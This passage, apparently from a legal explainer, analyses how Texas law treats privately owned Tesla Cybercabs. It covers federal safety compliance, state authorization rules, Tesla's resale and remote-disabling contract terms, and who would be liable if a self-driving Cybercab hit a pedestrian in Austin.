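| Federal outcome | If only the driving system must comply | If the whole car must comply |
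|---|---|---|
| NHTSA decides that the missing pedal violates the brake standard | The owner may keep using the car | The owner may not use the car until Tesla fixes it |
| NHTSA finds the violation inconsequential to safety | The owner may keep using the car | Still barred on a literal reading, because the car remains noncompliant |
| NHTSA exempts cars already sold | The owner may use the car | The owner may use the car on the terms of the exemption |
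| NHTSA closes its audit without a ruling | No change | No change, but a Texas court could still decide the point |

Applying the condition to the whole car would make Texas much stricter than the federal government, which lets an owner drive a noncompliant car while waiting for a repair. It would also produce odd results. If a batch of parking lamps failed the federal lighting standard, the owner of an ordinary Tesla could keep driving it, while a Cybercab with the same lamps would have to stay off the road. The Cybercab would also have been unlawful to use from the day Tesla built it, whether or not anyone had noticed the fault.

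The narrower reading seems more likely to succeed in a prosecution, where the owner would get the benefit of any ambiguity. TxDMV could more easily apply the condition to the whole car when deciding whether to register it, because refusing registration is not a criminal penalty. The legislature could settle the question by adding a few words in its next regular session, in January 2027.

### Why a private owner needs no authorization

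Section 545.455(c) requires authorization only to carry passengers or property without a human driver "in furtherance of a commercial enterprise." TxDMV confirms on its program page that individually owned vehicles in personal use do not need authorization.

Tesla's robotaxi service is subject to the requirement. Kothari reports in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* that the service offered rides in the Cybercab in both Austin and Dallas by November 19. Tesla cannot avoid the requirement by having staff watch the cars from an office. When Austin asked TxDMV about remote operation in 2025, the department answered that a human driver must, by definition, be inside the vehicle.

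A company applies for an authorization online, free of charge, by listing each vehicle and providing a signed statement that each one meets the six conditions. TxDMV must approve a complete application, and the authorization never expires. The department does not test how the cars drive. When a member of the public suggested a driving test for autonomous vehicles, TxDMV replied that this was outside its authority.

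Private owners therefore face only slightly less scrutiny at the start. The larger difference is that the state can suspend an authorization if a robotaxi later becomes dangerous, but a private owner has no authorization to suspend.

| | Tesla robotaxi | Private Cybercab in personal use |
|---|---|---|
| Six conditions | Apply | Apply |
| State authorization | Required | Not required |
| Plan for emergency responders | Required | Not required |
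| Who receives traffic citations | Tesla | The owner |
| Operating without authorization | A crime, counted separately for each day | No offense |
| TxDMV's special power to suspend or restrict operation | Applies | Does not apply |

A commercial operator submits its plan for emergency responders to the Texas Department of Public Safety. The plan must explain how police, firefighters and medical crews can tell whether the driving system is engaged, move and tow the car, and reach a support specialist, who must be available whenever the vehicle is in operation. Firefighters at the scene of a private Cybercab crash could use Tesla's guide for the same model, but Texas law does not require a support specialist to be available to them.

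Police can look up whether a car has an authorization. A private Cybercab would normally have none, and neither would one that someone was illegally running as a taxi. To tell the two apart, an officer would have to find out why the passenger was in the car.

TxDMV writes in its handout for officers that the "requirements and enforcement processes" of SB 2807 "do not apply to personal use". This is true of authorizations and the power to suspend them, but too broad as a description of the whole act. The six conditions apply to any automated motor vehicle, and the rules for commercial operators apply "in addition". Sending citations to the owner also makes little sense unless the act covers cars without an authorization, most of which will be private.

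An owner who broke one of the six conditions could show the handout to a judge. Texas law allows a defense for people who reasonably relied on certain official interpretations of the law, but a one-page information sheet for police is a doubtful basis for that defense. Even if the handout qualified, its statement about SB 2807 would not clearly remove the five conditions that come from the 2017 act.

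### Who could stop an unsafe private Cybercab?

To act against a robotaxi under section 545.459, TxDMV must find that the vehicle is not in safe operational condition and that its operation has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to. The department then gives the company notice and a reasonable time to correct the problem. If the company doesn't, TxDMV can suspend, revoke or restrict its authorization for that vehicle. The company can ask for a review and then a hearing, and if the hearing does not take place in time, the suspension or restriction ends automatically.

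TxDMV cannot use this procedure against a private Cybercab. The public complaint process it announced in *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026) also covers only vehicles in commercial operation. A neighbor who repeatedly sees a private Cybercab run a stop sign can report it to the police instead.

Besides issuing traffic citations, police can use section 547.004, reproduced in FindLaw's *General Offenses*, which makes it a misdemeanor to operate a vehicle so unsafe that it endangers someone, or for an owner to knowingly permit another to do so. Applying it to a Cybercab is awkward because the owner does not operate the car and the driving system may not count as "another". *General Offenses* adds that a court may dismiss the charge if the defendant fixes the defect before first appearing in court and pays a fee of no more than $10. If the defect is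 in the Cybercab's software, the owner has to wait for Tesla to fix it.

A private owner who breaks the six conditions faces light penalties. SB 2807 made it a crime to operate commercially without authorization, but it created no specific offense for breaking the conditions. A prosecutor would have to use the general traffic offenses, with their $200 fines, and would again have to explain what the owner did wrong. An owner who sent the car out after learning that its insurance had lapsed would be easy to convict, especially since Texas punishes driving without insurance separately. It would be much harder to convict an owner over a federal standard that Tesla says the car meets.

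The ordinary registration laws give TxDMV a stronger power. Under section 502.048, quoted in Counsel Stack's *Refusal to Register Unsafe Vehicle*, the department may refuse or revoke the registration of a vehicle that is "unsafe, improperly equipped, or otherwise unfit". This power is not limited to commercial vehicles. If TxDMV revoked a Cybercab's registration, the car would no longer meet one of the six conditions and would have to stay off the road. The department could then also revoke its title, according to Public.Law's *Grounds for Refusal to Issue or for Revocation or Suspension of Title*.

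Two provisions limit how TxDMV could use this power on automated cars. Section 545.459 is the main way to restrict a vehicle that operates under an authorization, so TxDMV probably can't revoke a robotaxi's registration to avoid the notice and hearing that section requires. Section 545.452 forbids state agencies to discriminate against automated vehicles, so TxDMV could refuse to register Cybercabs because they were dangerous, but not simply because they had no driver.

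TxDMV's handout for police mentions neither the registration power nor any action against private owners. According to the handout, the department may act against authorization holders only if a vehicle is operating in a way that could cause serious bodily injury. Tesla can disable the cars remotely, so in practice it may be the first to stop an unsafe private Cybercab.

### When private use becomes commercial

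Because Tesla makes its subscription mandatory, every trip may further the company's commercial enterprise. Tesla supplies the driving, limits where the car can go and employs the people who rescue it. If so, Tesla would be selling rides to the car's owner. Its authorization would have to cover each privately owned Cybercab, and it would receive the speeding tickets.

That argument would probably fail. The statute's test is the purpose of carrying the passenger. An owner going to the dentist is not furthering a business, and pays Tesla the same amount however many trips the car makes that month. A finance company also earns money every month from a car it leases out, but a family's drive to the beach in that car is not commercial transport. TxDMV excludes individually owned vehicles in personal use and makes no exception for those with subscriptions. The argument would be stronger if Tesla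 charged by the mile or kept title to the car.

The purpose of a trip poses a greater risk for owners who run small businesses. A florist who sends flowers to a customer in a private Cybercab is transporting property in furtherance of a commercial enterprise without a human driver, even if there is no separate charge for delivery. The same could be true of a real estate agent who takes a client to see a house, or a plumber who carries tools to a job. An ordinary commute seems to be personal, but neither the statute nor TxDMV's rules define "commercial enterprise."

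Operating commercially without authorization is a Class B misdemeanor, punishable by up to 180 days in jail and a fine of up to $2,000. Each day counts as a separate offense. The florist could therefore face a far heavier penalty for making unauthorized deliveries in a safe Cybercab than for taking a personal trip in an unsafe one.

The florist could apply for an authorization, since TxDMV accepts applications from sole proprietors. But the florist would have to certify in the application that the state has a plan telling emergency crews how to reach a support specialist, and only Tesla could realistically provide that plan. The florist would also need Tesla's permission under the purchase terms if the deliveries were paid work.

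### Joining Tesla's ride service

Musk has long promoted the idea that Tesla owners could earn money by adding their cars to a shared robotaxi network. Cybercab owners currently need Tesla's authorization to do this. Texas law would permit owners to join such a network because the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* lets a licensed ride company use automated vehicles that it owns or that operate "under a contract with the company". The act also waives the four-door requirement for ride-service cars, so the two-door Cybercab qualifies.

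A private Cybercab carrying paying passengers would need to operate under a state authorization. The simplest arrangement would be for Tesla to add the car to its own authorization. TxDMV requires an authorization holder to report each added vehicle within 30 days, by identification number, year, make and model. The department could then suspend or restrict that car if it became dangerous, without stopping the rest of the fleet.

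Who receives a citation would depend on what the car was doing at the time. The owner should get the ticket if the car sped while taking the owner to work, and Tesla should get it if the car was carrying a paying passenger. An officer who looked the car up would find it listed under Tesla's authorization in both cases, so Tesla and the owner would need trip records to correct any tickets issued to the wrong party.

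The required insurance would also change during the day. Texas ride companies or their drivers must have at least $1 million of coverage while a passenger is on board, and a smaller amount while the car is logged in and waiting for a request. SB 2807 applies these rules to automated vehicles by treating each one as a ride-service driver. The amounts depend on whether the car is using a ride network, so an owner who stays out of Tesla's service should need only the ordinary minimum, even though the provision, read alone, covers every automated vehicle in the state.

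### What Austin can regulate

Austin cannot require a permit for private Cybercabs or ban them from downtown, because Section 545.452(b) forbids cities and counties to regulate the operation of automated vehicles. The City of Austin says in *Autonomous Vehicles* that it cannot regulate them, but it quotes the older version of the statute, which also barred state agencies from doing so. Since SB 2807, state agencies may regulate automated vehicles as long as they do not discriminate against them.

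The city tried to influence the state's rules instead. In 2025 it asked TxDMV to require visible identification on automated vehicles, disclosure of which ones lack driver controls, and round-the-clock contacts to help the city keep the vehicles out of an area during an emergency. TxDMV rejected all three requests as outside its authority. Even if adopted, the requirements would have applied only to authorization holders.

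Austin keeps its general powers over its streets. It can set speed limits and school zones within state law, close a road for a festival, and have its police ticket a Cybercab that ignores the barriers. These rules apply to every vehicle, so they do not regulate automated vehicles specifically.

### Buying from a manufacturer in Texas

Texas generally prohibits carmakers from selling new cars directly to the public. Section 2301.476 of the Occupations Code bars a manufacturer from owning a dealership or acting as a dealer, with limited exceptions. Tesla has no independent dealers. It has long sold to Texans online and treated those sales as made in another state. Its Texas showrooms display cars but do not take orders.

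Tesla's online invitations for the Cybercab fit this arrangement. A buyer in Austin can order a car built in Austin and receive it there, though on paper the sale takes place elsewhere. The buyer still owes Texas vehicle tax and must title and register the car in Texas before using it.

The restriction applies to Tesla as the seller and does not make a Cybercab unlawful to own or use. Texans have registered Teslas bought this way for years. Because of the restriction, however, a Cybercab buyer has no local dealer to turn to in a dispute over the car and must deal with Tesla, which also controls the software.

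## Tesla's contract with Cybercab owners

A private buyer will own the Cybercab but will need Tesla's permission to sell or lend it, and Tesla can stop it from driving.

Axios obtained Tesla's initial sales agreements, and Muller's account is the main public source for their terms. Tesla also publishes a standard contract for its cars, the *Motor Vehicle Order Agreement*, whose wording dates from 2022. Cybercab buyers may sign a different version, so the standard contract is only a guide to theirs.

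### What the owner agrees to

Tesla can change the areas where the car may drive, and EconoTimes' *Tesla Puts Cybercab Ownership Behind a $299 Monthly Subscription* (2026) reports that the areas for private owners may differ from those for robotaxis. A buyer could therefore live where Tesla's robotaxis operate and still be unable to use a private Cybercab there.

Owners generally may not lend the car unless they ride along, though Tesla can authorize exceptions through its app. Texas law has no such rule. The restriction is especially odd for married couples. Texas is a community property state, so a car that one spouse buys with money earned during the marriage usually belongs to both, yet the other spouse might still need Tesla's approval to take it to work alone.

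Reports differ on whether the contract allows any paid work. TechSpot describes an outright ban on ride-hailing, deliveries and joining Tesla's own network, while Muller and EconoTimes report that Tesla can authorize such work. The difference matters little for now, because Tesla has not opened its network to customers' cars. Ashok Elluswamy has suggested it might do so in the second quarter of 2027.

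An owner may not sell or transfer the car without Tesla's permission. This presumably applies to gifts too. Muller reports that the contract sets a penalty of at least $50,000 for breaking this rule, and that Tesla can remotely disable the car.

According to Potter, Tesla may suspend autonomous driving if the owner breaks the subscription terms, which would leave a Cybercab stuck. Tesla must give 30 days' notice before raising the monthly fee. Owners who keep using the service after Tesla changes the rules are considered to have accepted them, and those who cancel mid-month get no refund for the remaining days.

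The subscription covers connectivity, remote support, roadside assistance and routine maintenance, including tires and windshield replacement. The owner pays for registration, parking, charging and cleaning, and must buy insurance.

That insurance may be hard to find. Standard auto policies do not usually cover the risks of self-driving cars, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026). One insurer, Roamly, announced a policy for Cybercab owners on November 18. Scott's *Roamly Targets Tesla* (2026), which reads like a press release, explains that the policy relies on data from Tesla's connection to the car. The article gives no price or coverage limits and does not say whether Roamly would pay for a crash that Tesla's software caused.

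### Disputes, liability, data and recalls

*Tesla's Safety Lawsuits Never Reach Courts Because Of The Fine Print* (Chemello, 2026) reports that every new Tesla sales contract has an arbitration clause, so the Cybercab's probably does too. Under the standard clause, an owner with a complaint writes to Tesla and waits 60 days. If the owner and Tesla cannot settle the dispute, a private arbitrator decides it instead of a judge or jury, and the owner cannot join a class action. Owners can opt out by sending Tesla a letter within 30 days of signing. Those who don't opt out can still use small claims court, but in Texas claims there are capped at $20,000, less than the price of the car.

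The standard agreement excludes "incidental, special or consequential damages" and limits the buyer's remedy to the deposit and fees paid before delivery. Tesla's subscription agreement for Full Self-Driving (Supervised) limits reimbursement to one monthly payment. A similar term for the Cybercab would cap a claim at $299.

No known clause covers indemnity or federal recalls, and the standard agreement has neither kind of clause. An indemnity clause would make the owner reimburse Tesla for claims that other people bring. The Safety Act requires Tesla to remedy a noncompliant or defective car, whatever the contract provides.

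Tesla has not published its terms on Cybercab owners' data. Its *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice* covers camera and sound data from riders in its taxis, not from owners of the cars. Texas requires a vehicle subscription agreement to disclose the recording of data such as speed and location, so the Cybercab's agreement should include this disclosure.

### Who controls the car

| Decision | Owner | Tesla |
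|---|---|---|
| Destination | Chooses it, within the permitted area | Sets the permitted area |
| Route | Has no steering control | Its software chooses the route |
| Speed | Has no pedals | Its software sets the speed |
| Software version | Has no known right to keep an older version | Issues updates and may stop issuing them |
| Service area | Has no say | Sets it and can change it |
| Maintenance | Charges and cleans the car | Provides routine maintenance through the subscription |
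| Whether the car moves at all | Can request or end a trip, or cancel the subscription | Can suspend driving or disable the car |

Apart from the charging and cleaning, the owner decides little more than a taxi passenger does.

### Why Tesla keeps this control

Tesla has not publicly explained each restriction, but some follow from how the car works. The Cybercab is designed for a geofenced area, as The Autopian notes, so Tesla has to limit where owners can send it. Tesla can also use the map to redirect cars around accidents, road closures and construction, according to Teslarati, and can add new districts as it finishes checking their intersections. Control over updates lets Tesla fix a dangerous fault in every car at once, including cars whose owners would have delayed the update.

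The safety case for the resale ban is weaker, because the software drives the same way whoever owns the car. Tesla does need to know whether a new owner lives in a service area and has accepted the subscription terms, but it could check both before activating the car, without a veto over the sale. It would have a better reason for the veto if NHTSA exempted the Cybercab on conditions that had to bind later owners.

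Tesla has used similar bans before to deter people from buying scarce models and reselling them at a profit. Fortune (2023) quoted a clause in the contract for the Cybertruck, Tesla's pickup, that let the company demand $50,000 or the proceeds of the sale, whichever was greater. Tesla dropped the clause within days, restored it a month later and then dropped it again, as InsideEVs' *Tesla Cybertruck $50,000 Anti-Flipping Clause Is Gone Again* reports. It later barred buyers of a limited edition of the Model S and Model X from reselling for a year, according to Electrek's *Tesla makes Signature Edition buyers sign no-resale agreement with $50,000 penalty*. Muller mentions no such time limit for the Cybercab.

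The limit on paid work is meant both to keep private cars out of commercial service, for which Texas requires authorization, and to protect Tesla's taxi business from competition from Cybercab owners.

### Is the $50,000 an enforceable sum or a penalty?

Texas law may not govern the contract, because Tesla's standard agreement applies the law of the nearest state where the company is licensed to sell cars, and Texas generally bars manufacturers from acting as dealers. But a Texas statute lets a buyer of goods costing $50,000 or less void an inconspicuous clause that chooses another state's law. The choice of state would probably matter little for the resale penalty, because nearly every state has adopted the same rule from the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on the sale of goods.

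Section 2.718 of the Texas Business and Commerce Code lets the parties to a contract fix damages in advance if the amount is reasonable in light of the expected or actual harm, the difficulty of proving the loss, and the inconvenience of obtaining another adequate remedy. An unreasonably large sum is void as a penalty. In *Phillips v. Phillips* (1991), the Texas Supreme Court refused to enforce a clause that set damages at ten times the actual loss. In *FPL Energy v. TXU* (2014), it rejected agreed damages because there was an "unbridgeable discrepancy" between them and the real loss. The party trying to avoid payment has to prove that discrepancy, as the court confirmed in *Atrium v. Houston Red C* (2020).

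Suppose an owner buys a Cybercab for $29,990 and, while the cars are scarce, sells it for $40,000 without asking Tesla. Tesla has already received its full price. It could argue that it might have charged the second buyer more itself, but that loss is only about $10,000. Its reputation might also suffer some harm if speculators bought up the first cars. Because such harm is hard to measure, Tesla has a legitimate reason to agree on a sum in advance, but that hardly justifies a sum one and two-thirds times the price of the car.

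Tesla's position is weaker if the same minimum damages apply whether an owner sells the car to a speculator or gives it to a daughter. In *Stewart v. Basey* (1952), the Texas Supreme Court struck down a lease clause that set the same damages for trivial and serious breaches. A $50,000 minimum with no maximum also looks more like a deterrent than an estimate of loss.

The clause would therefore probably be unenforceable, though Tesla could still recover any loss it proved. Unless the owner had opted out of arbitration, an arbitrator would normally decide that, and courts can rarely overturn an arbitrator's award for a mistake of law.

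### Can Tesla forbid a resale?

Judges have disfavored restraints on the resale of goods for centuries. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the US Supreme Court held that a company that had sold its patented printer cartridges could not use patent law to control what buyers did with them. The company could still rely on whatever rights it had under its contracts.

A Texas court would probably look at how long Tesla's restriction lasts and what legitimate purpose it serves. A one-year ban on reselling a scarce model is fairly easy to defend, but a permanent veto over resale is much harder to defend because the owner might never be able to recover any of the car's value. The Uniform Commercial Code also requires Tesla to perform the contract in good faith, so it could not properly refuse every buyer just to get the car back cheaply.

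The promise not to resell binds only the owner who made it. Someone who buys the car without knowing about the promise ordinarily gets good title, and Tesla cannot take back a fully paid-for car merely because the seller broke the promise. But the new owner needs a subscription, and Tesla has no general duty to provide one, so it could leave the buyer with a car that doesn't move. In practice, Tesla's ability to refuse a subscription restrains resale more than the $50,000 does.

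Remotely disabling the first owner's car is legally riskier for Tesla. Under the standard agreement, Tesla may disable a car if the buyer defaults, for example by giving false information in the order, but it must first give any notice the law requires. Tesla's security interest, a claim on the car like a lender's, ends when the buyer has met the contract's obligations. If Tesla disabled a fully paid-for car without a valid contractual right, the owner could sue for conversion, the wrongful control of someone else's property. Tesla could more easily justify suspending the driving service for an owner who had stopped paying for it.

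### If the driving service stops

An owner who stops paying has little basis for complaint if the car then stops working. The case is harder if Tesla withdraws the service or regulators bar the car from operating.

If Tesla removed Austin from its service area in 2029, it would not obviously breach the warranties in the Uniform Commercial Code, which mostly concern the condition of goods at delivery, not later business decisions about a working car. Tesla has also reserved the right to change its service areas. Its standard agreement allows it to stop software updates after a car's warranty expires, which would be a serious problem for a Cybercab.

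The owner could argue that Tesla gave an express warranty by selling the Cybercab as a purpose-built autonomous vehicle, because a seller's description can become a warranty under section 2.313. The owner could also argue that a right to adjust the map in good faith does not include a right to end the service. If Tesla was already planning to leave Austin when it sold the car and concealed this to make the sale, the owner could sue under the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act. A waiver of that act in a standard consumer contract is generally void.

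The owner's position is stronger if regulators bar the car from the road because it has no brake pedal, since the pedal was already missing at delivery. Section 2.314 implies a warranty that goods are fit for their ordinary purposes, and a car that nobody may use on the road is not fit for them. Tesla could reply that this warranty does not cover faults a buyer should have noticed on inspection. Anyone can see that the pedal is missing, but few buyers would know that this made the car unlawful to sell. If Tesla gave the buyer a written warranty, the federal Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act would also prevent it from completely disclaiming the implied one.

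The usual remedy is the difference between the car's value as delivered and its value as warranted. Under section 2.608, an owner may instead be able to return the car and recover the price if the fault substantially reduces its value to the owner. Tesla would point to its limit on liability, but under section 2.719, the ordinary remedies become available again when an exclusive remedy "fails of its essential purpose". For example, an exclusive remedy would fail in this way if it only refunded the $1,000 deposit on a car that cannot move. The owner generally has four years from delivery to sue for breach of warranty.

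The Texas lemon law offers owners a cheaper remedy. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles can order a manufacturer to replace or buy back a new vehicle after a reasonable number of failed repairs, but only for a defect that the written warranty covers. A decision by Tesla to leave Austin would probably not count as such a defect.

Tesla might argue that a government order excused it from providing the driving service. In *Centex v. Dalton* (1992), the Texas Supreme Court excused a company from paying a fee that federal bank regulators had prohibited. The defense applies when the parties assumed the event would not happen and the party relying on the defense did not cause it. Tesla is selling the Cybercab during NHTSA's audit, and it would be largely responsible for an order based on a faulty certification. Even if the defense succeeded, Tesla would have little basis for continuing to charge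 the monthly fee.

### Why the contract cannot remove an injured stranger's claims

Tesla cannot use its contract with a Cybercab's owner to cap the damages of a cyclist the car hits, or to send the cyclist's case to arbitration, because the cyclist did not sign the contract. The cyclist's claim arises under tort law, which applies whether or not the two sides have a contract. In *Darryl v. Ford* (1969), the Texas Supreme Court let people sue Ford after one of its trucks, whose brakes had failed, hit their car, even though they had not bought the truck.

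The same court held in *In re Labatt Food Service* (2009) that a dead worker's relatives had to arbitrate their wrongful-death claim because the worker had agreed to arbitration. The family of an owner who died in a Cybercab could also have to arbitrate, but the cyclist's family would not.

Tesla and the owner can still agree on how to divide the cost. Under an indemnity clause, Tesla might pay the cyclist and then demand the money from the owner. But Texas courts will make one party pay for the other's negligence under such a clause only if it says so expressly and conspicuously, so a general promise to cover "all claims" would not be enough. The owner's agreement to buy insurance does not replace the clause, because it does not commit the owner to pay for Tesla's negligence.

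## A hypothetical Cybercab crash in Austin

Suppose a privately owned Cybercab is taking its owner home from dinner in Austin. It turns left at an intersection and hits a pedestrian who stepped off the curb a moment before the walk signal. Twice that week, the owner had ignored a message in Tesla's app to clean a dirty front camera. The driving system still accepted trips, and on this one it braked too late. The pedestrian's damages for medical bills, lost earnings and pain total $1.2 million.

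A sensible lawyer would sue both the owner and Tesla in tort. The owner is easy to find but probably can't pay much. Tesla can pay, but the case against it is harder to prove.

### Is the owner liable just for owning the car?

In Texas, owning a car does not by itself make someone liable for a driver's negligence. In *Trice v. Bridgewater* (1935), the state's supreme court refused to make a father pay for a crash that his minor son had caused while using the family car for his own pleasure. The usual test appears in *Hanson v. Green*, a 1960 appeal about a daughter driving her father's car. The owner is liable for a driver's negligence only if that person was driving at the owner's direction or in the owner's interest or business.

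A Cybercab always drives at its owner's direction, in the sense that it goes where the owner sends it, but a court would probably treat the owner as a passenger who chose a destination. The pedestrian could argue that the software is like a chauffeur, whose employer pays for the chauffeur's mistakes. But an employer is liable because it has the right to tell the employee how to do the work, and a Cybercab owner can't tell the software how to turn left. A taxi passenger gives the driver an address without becoming liable for the driving. In SB 2807, the Texas Legislature defined the driving task to include steering, braking and responding to events, but not "determining destinations or waypoints".

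Florida generally makes a car's owner liable for anyone who drives it with permission. Miami, Orlando and Tampa are on Tesla's list of cities, so the same crash there could cost the owner much more if a court treated software as a permitted driver.

### What the owner did wrong

The owner is still liable for their own carelessness. Tesla's subscription covers routine maintenance, but the owner has to clean the car, and a jury could decide that a reasonable person would have wiped the camera after two messages. The pedestrian must also prove that the dirty lens contributed to the crash. If the car's records show that its other cameras had a clear view of the pedestrian, the owner's carelessness did not cause the injury.

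Sending the car out can be negligent too. An owner can usually assume that a car that accepts a trip can handle it. That assumption is less reasonable if the owner knows of a problem the system apparently hasn't detected, such as the car's failure to slow for people in the same crosswalk on three earlier evenings.

Ignoring a recall matters more when the defect is likely to cause a crash. If NHTSA's audit led to a recall over the missing brake pedal, an owner who put off the repair would rarely have caused a crash by doing so, because the software does the braking. Ignoring a recall for a loose camera mount would be far more serious. Tesla would probably install a software fix remotely, so the owner would have little to do.

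The police may ticket the owner for the car's failure to yield. Paying that ticket by mail is unlikely to hurt the owner in the pedestrian's lawsuit. Texas treats the payment as a plea of no contest, and a plaintiff generally can't use such a plea as an admission of fault.

The pedestrian might also sue the owner for negligent entrustment, a claim usually brought against someone who lends a car to a drunk driver. According to the Court of Civil Appeals of Texas (2001), the plaintiff must prove that the owner entrusted the car to an incompetent or reckless driver, that the owner knew or should have known this, and that the driver's negligence caused the crash. The court described the driver as "a person", so a judge would have to extend the claim to cover software.

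Even then, the owner would need to have foreseen this kind of crash. In *Allways Auto Group, Ltd. v. Steven Walters* (2017), a dealer lent a pickup to a customer who had been drinking. Eighteen days later, the customer got drunk again and drove into another truck. The Supreme Court of Texas held that the dealer was not liable, even if the customer had been visibly drunk when he collected the pickup. By the same reasoning, an owner who saw a Cybercab scrape a curb in December would not be liable for a crash in January in which it failed to detect a pedestrian.

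The claim also assumes that the owner controls how the car is used. Texas Bar Blog's *Absent respondeat superior a negligent entrustment action should not impose vicarious liability* (2018) reports that the Texas Supreme Court based entrustment liability on that control in 2007, and questions whether owning a thing is the same as controlling the person who uses it. With a Cybercab, Tesla has most of the control. According to the Court of Civil Appeals of Texas, several Texas courts have allowed entrustment claims against non-owners with a right to control the vehicle. The pedestrian could therefore bring this claim against Tesla, though there are better claims against the company.

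### Proving that the Cybercab was defective

The case against Tesla would mostly be about the design of the driving system. Under section 82.005 of the *Texas Civil Practice and Remedies Code*, the pedestrian has to prove that a safer alternative design existed and that the defect caused the injury. The alternative must be one that would probably have prevented the injury or significantly reduced its risk without substantially impairing the product's usefulness. It must also have been technologically and economically feasible when the product left Tesla's control. The jury then weighs the product's usefulness against its risks to decide whether Tesla's design was unreasonably dangerous.

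The best alternative on these facts is software that prevents a trip from starting until someone cleans the front camera. It would cost little, and Tesla would struggle to argue that it was infeasible because its app had already detected the dirt. The pedestrian could also propose lidar or radar, which some other robotaxis use alongside cameras. Tesla would reply that these sensors add cost and might not have changed the result.

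A brake pedal is a weaker alternative, even though the federal dispute centers on it. It would have helped only if the owner had been watching the road and reacted in time. Pedals can also cause crashes. Federal investigators found that the driver of a Tesla Model 3 that crashed into a Texas home and killed a 76-year-old woman had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

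The legislature wrote section 82.005 in 1993, when a car's design was fixed before it left the factory, but Tesla can change a Cybercab's driving software overnight. If an update in March introduces the fault and the crash happens in April, the pedestrian should be able to argue that the software left Tesla's control in March. Otherwise Tesla could defend the March software by pointing to what was feasible when it delivered the car.

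If Tesla fixed the fault after the crash, the Texas rules of evidence would not let the pedestrian use the fix to prove that the earlier software was defective. If Tesla denied that a better design was feasible, however, the pedestrian could use the fix to show that it was. A written notice from Tesla telling owners about the defect, such as a recall letter, would be admissible to prove the defect.

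A crash alone does not prove a defect. If a human had been driving, the pedestrian could show that the driver turned into an occupied crosswalk, and a jury would know what a careful driver does. To prove a defect in Tesla's software, the pedestrian needs engineers to explain what the software detected, what it should have done and how to write a better version. That evidence could easily cost several hundred thousand dollars, which is a lot to spend on a $1.2 million claim and makes smaller claims hard to bring. Texas courts could reduce the cost by accepting a breach of the traffic code as evidence that the driving was unreasonably dangerous, but the pedestrian would still have to show an alternative design under section 82.005.

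If the camera had come loose because a worker installed it badly, the pedestrian could claim a manufacturing defect instead. The pedestrian would then have to show that the car departed from Tesla's design, but would not have to propose a better design.

A claim over defective warnings is less promising. A better warning to the owner would have protected the pedestrian only if the owner had acted on it, and this owner ignored two messages. The claim would be stronger if the messages had said "clean camera for best video quality" even though the dirt made the car slower to detect people.

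### Negligence in running the service

Tesla employees keep making decisions about a private Cybercab after the sale, and a careless decision can support an ordinary negligence claim. Suppose Tesla's records showed four near misses at this intersection in November and an employee left it on the map. The pedestrian could then argue that a reasonable company would have removed the intersection from the map, whether or not better software was possible.

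Tesla would have reason to resist that description. Chapter 82 defines a products liability action to include any claim over a defective product, even one based on negligence. If the complaint is that the software turned badly, the pedestrian probably has to prove an alternative design even if they call the software a service. The negligence claim is strongest when the mistake is unrelated to the design, for example when a remote worker drives a stranded Cybercab into someone.

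### Can the pedestrian sue the "operator"?

Texas law makes the automated driving system the operator while it is engaged, but the pedestrian can't sue the system because it is not a person or a company. It also has no assets from which to collect a judgment. SB 2807 doesn't establish who must pay the pedestrian's damages, since it covers only who receives the traffic ticket.

This could leave a gap in an ordinary negligence case. The owner would say that the system was driving, and Tesla would say that it built the system but was not the operator. The pedestrian would answer that naming the system as operator doesn't excuse the company that designed it, and that nothing in SB 2807 limits product claims. The operator rule may also help the pedestrian, because it establishes that the traffic code applied to the software's driving, so Tesla can't argue that nobody had a duty to yield.

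Texas also prevents defendants from shifting blame onto the software. Chapter 33 of the Texas *Civil Practice and Remedies Code* requires the jury to divide responsibility among "persons": the claimant, the defendants, anyone who has settled and any responsible third party a defendant has named. Software isn't in any of these categories, so if the jury thinks the system drove badly, it has to assign that fault to whoever is legally responsible for the system, which will usually be Tesla.

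### The presumption for cars that meet federal standards

Section 82.008 gives manufacturers a defense that could end the design claim. The law presumes that the manufacturer is not liable if the design complied with mandatory federal safety standards. Those standards must have applied to the product when it was made and "governed the product risk that allegedly caused harm".

The presumption can defeat a large damages award. In *American Honda Motor Co., Inc. v. Sarah Milburn* (Supreme Court of Texas, 2024), an Uber passenger was paralyzed after a crash in which a detachable seat belt held only her shoulder. Her lawyers had 53 people try the belt, and 50 fastened it wrong. The jury found the design negligent, and the trial court awarded her just under $26 million from Honda. The supreme court threw out the award because a federal standard expressly allowed the belt and she had not overcome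 the presumption.

Tesla would have much more trouble using the presumption against the pedestrian. No federal standard in force tests whether an automated driving system detects people and yields to them. The closest precedent is *Kia Motors Corporation and Kia Motors America, Inc. v. Lawrence Ruiz* (reproduced on FindLaw), a 2014 decision about an airbag that failed to open. Kia's car had passed the federal crash test, but that test assumes that the airbag opens, and the family claimed that bad wiring had kept it shut. The court held that the standard did not govern that risk, so Kia got no presumption.

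Tesla might argue that the relevant risk is a car failing to stop in time, and that Standard 135 governs this risk because it limits stopping distances. But the braking tests assume that the brakes have been applied, just as the crash test assumed that the airbag would open. The pedestrian claims that the software applied them too late. In a case that reached the Fifth Circuit (2023), Honda proposed a similarly broad definition of the risk, "the risk of injury in a side-impact collision", but the trial judge chose a narrower one. In 2024 NHTSA adopted a standard for automatic emergency braking that covers pedestrians, but it gave manufacturers until September 2029 to comply, so the standard would not have applied to a Cybercab built in 2026.

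Tesla's position in the NHTSA audit also makes the presumption harder to raise. Tesla certifies the Cybercab apparently in part on the view that some standards do not apply to a car without controls. If that view is wrong, the design did not comply with those standards. If it is right, the standards were not "applicable to the product at the time of manufacture". Either way, Tesla cannot use them to raise the presumption. It could still rely on standards that it accepts and meets, such as those on seat belts, but these do not address the risk of hitting a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

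Suppose instead that the Cybercab had backed over a child in a driveway. FindLaw's text describes an earlier case in which one of Ford's SUVs did that, and Ford received the presumption because the SUV met Standard 111, which covers mirrors and rear visibility. The Cybercab has no side mirrors, and NHTSA is asking whether it meets that standard. If it doesn't, Tesla could lose this defense.

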